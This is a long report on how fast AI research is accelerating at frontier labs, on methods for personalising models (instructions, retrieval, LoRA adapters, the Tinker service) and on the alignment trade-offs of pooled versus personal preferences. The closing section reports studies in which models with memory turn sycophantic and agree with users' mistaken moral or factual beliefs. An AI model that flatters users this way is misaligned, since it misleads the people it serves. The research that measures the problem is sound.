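The evidence from late 2026 matters mainly because it suggests the world could move from the middle column of the table towards the right-hand one. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and looking at internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with well-defined goals.

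The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included.

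Doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' labour, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.) Capability depends on both computing power and methods, and AI is mostly speeding up the methods, so those must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, multiplying labour by *x* multiplies the rate of discovery by only √x, so labour must have risen by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

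The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions mainly because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By that they mean the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

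It is still unclear whether growth will keep accelerating. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a feedback loop with three links: better models do more research work, more work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he did before. The second is less certain because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a shortage could slow progress later even though it hasn't prevented a doubling so far. He thinks the loop may or may not keep accelerating growth. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is more alarmed, partly because METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

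Others doubt that AI caused most of the speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread, nostalgebraist (2024) responds to METR by comparing individual labs. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, rewarding them for correct answers. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted the same technique a year later. If nostalgebraist is right, the speed-up is a one-off gain and is weak evidence about self-improvement.

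The same comparison is the closest thing here to evidence of how acceleration affects a lead. OpenAI's speed-up put it ahead of its rivals for a while, and then Anthropic's put it ahead of OpenAI. Each lab doubled its pace once, and so far neither has gained a lasting lead.

### Falling loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shared the pre-training loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

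This apparently dramatic acceleration has an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that METR found no matching break in two broad capability indexes. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

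Loss also leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A rival could therefore match a leader's loss and still be well behind in capability.

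All of these measurements compare AI with its own past. METR's time horizons show how fast the best public models are improving, whoever makes them, and its Anthropic assessment compares that company with its own past. OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures can't be compared because they use different test data. The AI Futures Project predicts when a certain level of ability will arrive, which leaves open whether the second company will reach it a week or a year after the first. To measure a lead, someone would have to give the labs' best internal models the same tests on the same day.

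Even the tests may be too narrow. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. If research depends heavily on the judgement needed to design good evaluations, a lead on coding tasks may not turn into a lead in self-improvement.

### Models that labs keep to themselves

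Public models can give a misleading picture of who is ahead, because labs finish models before they release them. If one lab waits four months and another waits one, the first lab's true lead is three months longer than its public lead. A public lead of one month would then be a true lead of four. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the true ratio would be 2.2, but outsiders would calculate 1.2.

There is little evidence on how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones. METR's chart of Anthropic's progress includes two unreleased models that share dates with public ones and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay calculates that this is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year, but suspects that each is another version of the public model beside it, so a new model might be further ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*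 that an unreleased model in OpenAI's loss chart improves on GPT-6.2 by a further step.

A lab can also widen its lead by holding a model back. Its own researchers can use the model to build the next one, while rivals have only the models on sale. This is one of the few ways a leader could make growth depend on its own capability and keep the benefit to itself. If the lab sells the model, every rival's programmers can use it too.

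### Could rivals contain a leader?

An AI system might gain a lasting lead without a decisive attack. More ability brings in more money and chips, which can produce more ability, so a small advantage can grow. Companies and empires usually stop benefiting from growth at some point because their parts work badly together. Copies of one AI could share information far faster than people do and might have fewer conflicting interests, so the system could keep benefiting from growth for longer.

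The main reason to doubt this outcome is that rivals can join forces. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, the weaker players usually notice who is about to win and gang up on them, and the great powers of Europe did something similar from about the eighteenth century. If capabilities simply add up, a leader 2.2 times as capable as each of its rivals could beat any one of them but may lose to three together. Such alliances may keep several powerful AI systems in place for a long time, even if one is always slightly ahead.

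Members of such a coalition would need to recognise the danger, and at present they can see only part of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and told METR that it did so to keep out information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible precaution for a company in a race, but it also prevents rivals from judging how far ahead Anthropic is. OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed its loss figures, and Pachocki acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stands. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve.

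The members also have to act together, and so far there has been more discussion of this than action. Pachocki proposes that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and that no lab cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan also wants to work on shared measures. But a limit on loss alone would leave the leader free to improve its models through reinforcement learning, or to use the wait to develop better training methods. Rivals that kept to the limit might then fall further behind.

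Theft could help the followers catch up more than diplomacy could. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights. A stolen copy would almost close the gap until the leader trained its next model, but it would also put a dangerous system in more hands. Protecting the weights would reduce that danger but help the leader stay ahead, which is a drawback for anyone who hopes that several powers will balance each other.

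Time is the hardest condition to meet. With a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, a four-month lead looks containable, and the changes of leader since 2024 support this. If AI research sped up until capability doubled every month, the same lead would make the leader 16 times as capable as a follower four months behind. A coalition would then need at least seventeen such followers to outmatch it, far more than the number of developers at the frontier.

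## How are models personalised, and how far does it go today?

Other people can adapt the leading base models, whoever trains them. The methods range from typing a sentence to training a new model from scratch. Deeper methods can change more of a model's behaviour, but they cost more, and the customer has to repeat much of the work when a better base model comes out.

| Method | What changes | What it takes | Who usually holds the result | When the base model changes |
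|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Text the model reads before each request | A few sentences | The user or the deployer | The text carries over but may need rewriting |
| Stored memory and retrieval | Facts added to each request | Past conversations or documents | The company that runs the product | The notes carry over if the user can export them |
| A model of one user's preferences | Which answers the system picks | Many choices or ratings by the user | The company that runs the product | Mostly carries over, because it judges finished answers |
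| Adapter | A small set of extra weights | Often thousands of examples, and tens to thousands of dollars | The customer or the host | Needs retraining |
| Full post-training | Potentially every weight | More data and about ten times the chips needed to run the model | The customer if the weights are open, otherwise the provider | Needs repeating |
| Training from scratch | Everything | Trillions of tokens and, at the frontier, hundreds of millions of dollars | The developer | The developer trains a new one |

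### Changing what the model reads

Instructions take effect at once and cost almost nothing, but they don't always override habits that training has built into the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes an attempt to make the company's model, also called Inkling, write without the letter "e". Prompting alone couldn't do this reliably, so staff asked Inkling to fine-tune itself. It wrote its own training examples and tests, ran the training and loaded the new weights.

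Memory adds facts rather than rules, and the software has to find the relevant ones. It converts each saved note into a list of numbers, and notes with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts each new request the same way, finds the notes with the closest lists and puts their text in front of the request. Organisations use the same technique, called retrieval, to supply a model with text from their documents. The model receives only the notes that the search finds, so if the search misses one about a user's nut allergy, the model may suggest a recipe with almonds.

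A system can also learn what a user likes without being told. One common approach is to train a separate, smaller model to give each possible answer a score, *s*, so that the scores predict which of two answers the user will choose:

probability of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that the user prefers answer 1 is 50%. It rises to 73% if answer 1 scores one point higher, and to 95% if it scores three points higher. The main model can then write several answers, and the software can show the one with the highest score. Few people will make thousands of comparisons, so developers can start with a scoring model trained on many people's comparisons and estimate only a few numbers for each user, such as how much they value short answers.

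Replacing the base model is often difficult, even though these methods leave it unchanged. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live system during the past year while keeping the software around it. Among those companies, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, 36% needed more than a month, and only 13% found it almost effortless. The same instructions may work well with one model and badly with another.

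### One base model, thousands of adapters

An adapter changes the model's calculations rather than its reading material. Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer of the network receives a list of numbers, *x*, multiplies it by its matrix *W* and passes on the result, *Wx*. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in *W*. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving *W* as it is and training a small addition to it, a method they called low-rank adaptation:

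W′ = W + BA

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The product *BA* is the same size as *W*, so the two can be added. The developer chooses *r*, the rank, and keeps it small. *A* reduces the input to *r* numbers, and *B* expands them to *d* numbers. *B* starts as all zeros, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model.

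Training only has to find *r* × (*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *d* × *k*. In GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the matrices that Hu and colleagues adapted have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns. With a rank of 4, the counts for one matrix are:

- every weight: 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944
- the adapter: 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304

Two such matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers come to about 18.9 million adapter weights, compared with 175 billion in the whole model. The base model takes up 350 gigabytes and the adapter about 35 megabytes. One base model with a hundred different adapters therefore needs about 354 gigabytes, whereas a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes. An adapter for each of a billion people would take 35 petabytes, which a large cloud company could store without much trouble.

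Many customers can also share one running model. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that calculates *Wx* for many customers' requests at once, because *W* is the same for all of them, and then adds each customer's own *BAx*. In the GPT-3 example, the shared step takes about 1,500 times as many multiplications as the personal one. The system keeps all the adapters in ordinary memory and copies only those in use to the graphics chip (GPU). It served thousands of adapters on a single GPU with little slowdown.

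Adapters in commercial use are often larger. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) puts them at around 1% of the model's size and gives an example of 2 gigabytes each. Cloud providers run hundreds of such adapters on a group of servers. A billion 2-gigabyte adapters would take two exabytes, nearly sixty times as much storage as in the GPT-3 example. Adapters for individuals would therefore probably have to be smaller than the ones companies now use.

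People disagree about how much an adapter can do. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that models trained this way often produce worse output than fully fine-tuned ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if they covered all the layers, but fell behind when the data exceeded their capacity. Even a rank-1 adapter was enough for reinforcement learning, which provides little more information than whether each attempt succeeded. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. If each attempt yields one bit of information, right or wrong, the model has about 320,000 bits to learn, while a rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has 3 million weights.

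Thinking Machines sells adapter training, so it benefits from this conclusion, but it tested a wide range of ranks and reported where adapters fail. A more serious doubt is that two models could score equally on the training task and still behave differently elsewhere. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA adapters and full fine-tuning change the weight matrices in structurally different ways.

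Adapters also depend completely on their base model, because the numbers in *BA* are corrections to one particular *W*. Apple, for example, gave app developers a toolkit for training adapters for its on-device model. Each adapter took up about 160 megabytes, according to *Training Custom Adapters*, and worked with only one version of the model. When a developer asked for the next version of the toolkit in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the reply was that Apple had stopped supporting adapters as of OS 27. Developers who still had their training data could not use it to make adapters for the new system.

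### Full post-training and training from scratch

Full post-training produces a new set of weights that runs without the original. It takes far more memory than training an adapter, because the computer must store extra numbers for every weight being trained. Hu and colleagues needed 1.2 terabytes to train GPT-3 this way and 350 gigabytes with an adapter. If the base model has open weights, the customer can keep the result for good. The maker of the programming tool Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, from an open model. According to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026), that model was Kimi K2.5.

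Deep post-training can take a great deal of compute. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone ran on 2,048 GPUs for nine days for Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines introduced in November 2026. That is about 442,000 GPU-hours, or $1.8 million at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour. Few organisations would spend this much to adapt a model to their own needs, particularly if they had to do it again a few months later.

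Training from scratch gives an organisation the most control, because it can choose the data and no outside provider can withdraw the base model. Thinking Machines trained the first Inkling, released in July 2026, on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The model has 975 billion weights, and the company acknowledged that it wasn't the strongest available. Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion from investors a year earlier, and very few organisations that want a custom model can raise that much. Some training is publicly funded instead. Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, code and training data.

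### What Tinker's customers can do

Thinking Machines expects most customers to start from somebody else's base model. To help them, it launched Tinker in October 2025, a service that trains adapters on open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) explains that the customer writes a program that supplies the examples and defines what counts as a good answer, while Tinker supplies the GPUs and handles breakdowns. The program calls four functions, which generate text, calculate how the weights should change, apply the change and save the result. The customer owns the data, and Thinking Machines promises not to train on it.

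This has made the computing for customisation cheap. Training Inkling 2 Small costs $1.50 per million tokens at the standard length, so one pass through 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would cost a firm $15. Finding good examples and working out how to test the result will probably cost more.

AI agents are starting to do some of that work too. In one demonstration, Inkling 2 Small had up to 12 hours and $500 to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, to predict things like the weather and visits to Wikipedia pages. It wrote the tests, prepared the data and corrected a mistake in its own setup. When reinforcement learning made the predictions overconfident, it went back to training on examples. It finished in 4 hours and 17 minutes and spent $426. Errors on new data were about 15% lower than before.

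On a test of how accurately a model uses software tools, a small Qwen model scored 42.9 before customisation, 63.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 70.6 with a newer method, in which expert examples guide the model as it learns from its own answers. Thinking Machines also reports that business customers have trained models that beat frontier models on the customers' own tasks. The company and its customers chose to publicise these successes, so they show what customisation can achieve but not how often it succeeds.

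One result suggests that people who customise models will keep depending on whoever makes the best base models. Thinking Machines trained several models to analyse investments from companies' earnings calls, using the same data and method for each. Inkling 2 Small needed 75 training steps to reach the level that its predecessor, Inkling-Small, reached after 200, and it finished with a higher score. A customer who keeps using an old base model may therefore need more training and still get a worse result.

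Customers may also have to wait before they can download a model they have fine-tuned. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced the model with closed weights and a plan to release them a week later, after outside safety tests. Customers could fine-tune it on Tinker immediately, but they couldn't download the results until the base model's weights were public.

### How many organisations train their own variants?

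Post-training is growing but still uncommon. In Menlo Ventures' 2026 survey of American enterprises, 10% of AI builders post-train models, up from 6% in 2025, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Of those who do, 91% rely on outside partners. Cursor's maker, for example, used the company Fireworks to run its models during reinforcement learning.

If 9% of the 10% who post-train work without a partner, only about 0.9% of AI builders post-train alone. These figures are imprecise because Menlo's survey covered about 400 decision-makers, of whom at most about 40 could have been post-training. Even if all 400 were AI builders and the 2025 survey was the same size, the four-point rise would have a margin of error of nearly four points. Post-training has probably become more common, but the survey can't show how fast.

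Thinking Machines argues that few companies customised models because no good platform existed, but a lack of tools can't be the whole explanation. Its own service had been running for almost a year when Menlo did the survey, and nine in ten builders still didn't post-train. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 18% named difficulty with fine-tuning or customising as a challenge of using open models, compared with 27% for infrastructure costs and 26% for security, privacy or compliance. Many companies may get what they need from instructions and retrieval. Others may reasonably expect the next base model to outperform their customised version of the current one.

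Outside partners also affect who controls the variants, because a host can switch off any adapter that its customer hasn't downloaded.

### What a personal computer can run

People could avoid depending on a host by running models on their own machines, but those models would be weaker. Mozilla compared the best models for different kinds of hardware on an index of benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top model, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below. For scale, Inkling 2 Small scored 18 points higher on Artificial Analysis's index than Inkling-Small, which came out about three months earlier.

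Memory is the main limit on which models people can run on their own devices. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming GPU, has 32 gigabytes. If each weight is compressed to four bits, the card can hold at most 64 billion weights, and fewer in practice because it also needs room for the conversation. Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion weights, so it would need at least ten such cards. It uses only 17 billion of them for each token, which makes it faster, but the computer still has to store the rest. Phones have much less memory. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion weights. At two bits each, they fit in roughly 0.75 gigabytes.

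The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage has argued that personal hardware lags data centres by years. Epoch AI found a smaller gap in August 2025, when models that ran on a single gaming GPU matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It said the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that a model running on an RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models of mid-2026, in about 18 months. Open models were already about four months behind closed ones, so the total lag behind closed models would be nearly two years.

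The difference between these estimates matters a great deal when models improve quickly. METR measured a doubling time of 3.6 months for the length of tasks that models can handle. At that rate, a lag of 6 months means the leading model can handle tasks about 3 times as long, a lag of 12 months means 10 times, and a lag of 22 months means nearly 70 times. A data centre can also run thousands of agents on one problem, while a home computer may manage only a few. Brundage's point is therefore stronger for the total amount of work a person's AI can do than for the quality of a single answer.

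Small models are still good enough for many narrow jobs. Farmers in East Africa, for example, use a model that runs offline on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava plants. But a personal agent close to the frontier has to run in a data centre, so its user will usually have to reach it through a company that owns such hardware.

### Many configurations, few base models

The "many models" at the end of 2026 are mostly configurations. ChatGPT's users alone can have more than a billion sets of instructions and memories, all applied to the same few sets of weights. Separately trained weights are much rarer, since only about a tenth of AI builders post-train models, and the adapters that some of them produce can't run without a base model.

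Independent base models are rarer still. Tinker started with 14 models and has since added more than 20, but they all come from eight families: Qwen, Llama, Nemotron, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Inkling. Even these families aren't fully independent. Thinking Machines trained Inkling 2 Small partly on records of Kimi K3 carrying out tasks, so it may behave like Kimi K3 in some ways even though it counts as a new base model.

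## Is a model that is aligned to its user an aligned model?

A personalised model may predict exactly what its user wants, but it can still harm other people, or give the user what they like rather than what is good for them. People want different things, and the developer of a model that everyone shares has to choose between them.

That choice has often rested with very few people. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) note that developers typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, who worked under guidelines from a handful of researchers. They also cite a test in which WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, favoured Western and American customs when researchers asked it what a wedding looks like.

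### The case for aligning models to their users

Thinking Machines bases part of its case on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the most useful knowledge is local, short-lived and hard to put into words. A shopkeeper who rearranges a display knows things about those customers that nobody has written down, some of which will be out of date next month. The company concludes that AI should keep learning from people where they work. At present, a few labs train most models and then freeze them. Thinking Machines accepts that chess and mathematics are different, because the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden.

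In the essay's passage on "decentralized alignment", Thinking Machines also argues that people's values don't merge into a single set, so anyone who aligns one model for everybody has to overrule some people's values. If all AI gets its values from one source, whoever captures that source can change everybody's AI at once. The company adds that values have to be in the weights, so people need to be able to train the weights themselves. It wants alignment to come from many AIs that people train in different places, and that disagree, compete and learn from each other.

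Local knowledge is a good reason to give a model local information, but a firm can do much of that with retrieval, without giving its model separate values. The comparison with markets is also incomplete, because prices reflect roughly what a good costs other people to supply, while a personalised model gets no such signal when its user's request harms a stranger. Pollution is the standard example of this problem, since markets produce too much of it unless somebody taxes or forbids it.

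The worry about capture is more convincing, but it also applies to personalised models that share base models. Someone who tampered with one of the eight model families on Tinker before its release could affect thousands of supposedly independent variants.

There is some evidence that training the weights matters. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people preferred answers from models fine-tuned on users' preferences over those from models that only had the user's details in their instructions. But people can like a model's answers even if the model doesn't share their values.

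*Guardian Angels* (Branwen, 2026), an essay that Thinking Machines cites, proposes a more extreme kind of personalisation. Each model would imitate one person's personality, values and preferences, so that it amplifies the person instead of replacing them. Branwen writes that this "weakly" solves the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who works for you to pursue your goals rather than their own, by making the model as much like the person as possible. But a faithful copy of a person who cheats would probably be willing to cheat too.

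Windows on Theory published a similar argument six days after Thinking Machines' essay. The post compares today's AI systems to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, which led hobbyists to develop the personal computer, and warns that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away people's freedoms. But its author also wants developers to train guardrails into their models. So someone can want power over AI to be spread widely and still want all models to share some limits.

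### What pooled preferences do to minorities

The usual alternative to personalisation is to pool everyone's preferences. Developers collect many people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a scoring model to them, using the same formula that a personalised system can use for one user. The pooled model gives each answer a single score for the whole population.

Suppose 60% of people want short answers and 40% want long ones. A scoring model fits their choices best when it scores the short answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, points higher than the long one. The scores would be the same if everyone mildly preferred short answers and chose them 60% of the time, because the scoring model has no information about who made which choice. If a developer then trains a model to get the highest score, it will always write short answers, and the 40% who want long ones will never get them.

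With more than two answers, the result is less obvious. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that this kind of training combines hidden differences between people by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is the sum of its shares of the vote against each alternative. If the data cover every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores satisfy this equation for every answer *a*:

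sum over *b* of 1 / (1 + e^−(s_a − s_b)) = sum over *b* of p(a, b)

Here s_a is answer *a*'s score. Each term on the left is the predicted chance that a person chooses *a* over *b*, and p(a, b) is the share of people who actually do. The right-hand side is therefore *a*'s Borda count plus one half, which comes from comparing *a* with itself. The left-hand side increases with *a*'s score, so the answer with the highest Borda count always gets the highest score.

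Suppose the example also includes a medium-length answer, and 60% of people prefer short, then medium, then long, while the other 40% prefer medium, then long, then short.

| Answer | Votes against short | Votes against medium | Votes against long | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

The medium answer wins, although 60% of people prefer the short one. Without long answers in the comparisons, the short answer would have won by 60 to 40. The model's behaviour therefore depends partly on which alternatives the developer happened to show people.

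Pooling benefits the minority in this case, but it can be dangerous for people who badly need something that most users don't want. Suppose 90% of users find a warning about eating disorders slightly annoying when they ask for diet advice, and the other 10% need it. When their preferences are pooled, the answer without the warning scores 2.2 points higher. If the warning lowers each annoyed user's welfare by 1 unit and raises each vulnerable user's by 20, leaving it out reduces average welfare by 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 units per user. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that scoring models predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number, because a wide range can alert developers to hidden disagreement.

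### Can one model serve people who disagree?

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a single model can reflect many people's values. An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question, or one answer that combines them. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable. A steerable model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when someone asks it to. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

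In the original example, an Overton-pluralistic model might give a short answer with a longer explanation underneath. A steerable model would learn which length each user wants, and could satisfy everyone. A distributionally pluralistic model would write short answers 60% of the time, whoever was asking, so it would satisfy only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of requests. Always writing short answers would satisfy 60%. Matching a population's preferences is useful for simulating an opinion poll, but it serves individuals poorly.

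*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that personalisation is a form of steerable pluralism. It gives people answers that suit them, but they may never see the views of people who disagree with them. An Overton-pluralistic model shows them those views, though someone has to decide which are reasonable enough to include.

None of this requires a separate model for each group. Modular Pluralism, an earlier system, combined a base model with models for particular communities and needed another model to summarise their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to present several perspectives on its own.

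It can be hard to tell whether steering has worked. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined whether models make decisions the way a particular organisation does. In one field, the models' final decisions were about equally accurate, even though the models differed greatly in how well they followed the organisation's reasoning. A bank could therefore test its personalised model on past loan applications, get good results, and not notice that the model was applying another organisation's values until an unusual case came up.

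### When serving the user costs other people

Disagreement about answer length is easy to solve because one person's long answer doesn't affect anyone else, but other requests do affect other people. Suppose 10% of users each want help with something that raises their own welfare by 1 unit and lowers outsiders' welfare by 5, such as flooding a small business with fake reviews. If a model serves these users perfectly, total welfare falls by 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4 units per user, averaged over all users.

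If getting the right length of answer is also worth 1 unit, the two effects can be combined:

| Model | Value of answer length | Users' gain from harmful acts | Cost to outsiders | Total per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed style, refuses harmful acts | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Personalised, no limits | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Personalised, refuses harmful acts | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The harm to outsiders cancels the entire gain from personalisation. Adding a limit restores that gain, unless the limit also blocks so many harmless requests that each user loses 0.4 units.

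The model without limits, however, is best for its users, giving them 1.1 units on average. A company that judges its product by user satisfaction would choose that model, and competition for customers would push it towards the same choice. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the model is directly aligned but not socially aligned. Personalisation can keep a model from overruling people who merely have different tastes, but it does not solve the problem of people whose wishes harm others.

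### Benefits and risks for users and society

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues define personalised alignment as making the model's predictions depend on the user. An ordinary language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, with probability p(w_t | w_<t). A personalised one predicts it with probability p(w_t | w_<t, U_i), where U_i stands for what the system knows about user *i*. They compare this to a bespoke suit, as opposed to choosing the best fit from a rack of existing models. Their review of earlier research on AI, social media and recommendation systems produced a long list of possible effects:

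| | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| For the user | Faster and more useful answers, respect for the user's values, more control, companionship | Effort of giving feedback, dependence, reinforced biases, profiling, treating the AI as human, loss of privacy |
| For society | Better access for people whom technology serves badly, more diverse values, wider participation, higher productivity | Unequal access, polarisation, malicious use, job losses, environmental costs |

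Many of the risks come from the benefits. A very useful assistant is easy to depend on, and a sympathetic one encourages people to reveal more. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues do not claim that users would, on reflection, endorse what a personalised model does for them. A system that learns from clicks and ratings is learning from choices people make in the moment, which may differ from the ones they would make after thinking about it.

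When Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues wrote this in May 2024, ChatGPT had only just gained a memory, and most of the items on the list were predictions based on older technology. Researchers have since tested several of these predictions.

### Does personalisation make models flatter people?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them when it shouldn't. A personalised model has more opportunity to do this because it has more information about what its user believes.

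In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 38 students at American colleges a chatbot for two weeks, and the students sent it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts from Reddit, in all of which readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the person was in the wrong.

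Without information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro was sycophantic 30% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 was sycophantic 36% of the time. Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the user had told the chatbot, raised the rate by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini and 33 for Claude. Adding the full conversations raised it by only 12 points for Gemini and 2 for Claude. GPT-5.1's rate didn't change significantly in either case. Conversations that had nothing to do with the user also added 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama 4 Scout, so some of the effect wasn't due to personal information.

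In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why a summary causes more flattery than the conversation it came from. They simulated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality, and later asked the model a question on the subject. They used only questions the model answered correctly without any context, and measured how often it switched to the user's wrong answer.

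| What GPT-5.2 received | Switched on moral questions | Switched on science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from the memory system Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The memory systems tended to save the user's beliefs and discard the assistant's objections. For example, if a user says it is fine to read a partner's messages and the assistant explains why it isn't, the system might save only the user's opinion, which the model later receives without the objection. When the simulated user admitted the mistake, the rate for Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. But memory helped when the user had been right, correcting between 72% and 87% of the models' wrong answers to moral questions.

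Memory therefore seems to pull answers towards whatever the user believes, true or not. Bensal and colleagues found that also saving the assistant's replies, or a summary of the whole exchange, substantially reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at remembering facts. At least part of the problem therefore comes from careless engineering rather than personalisation itself.

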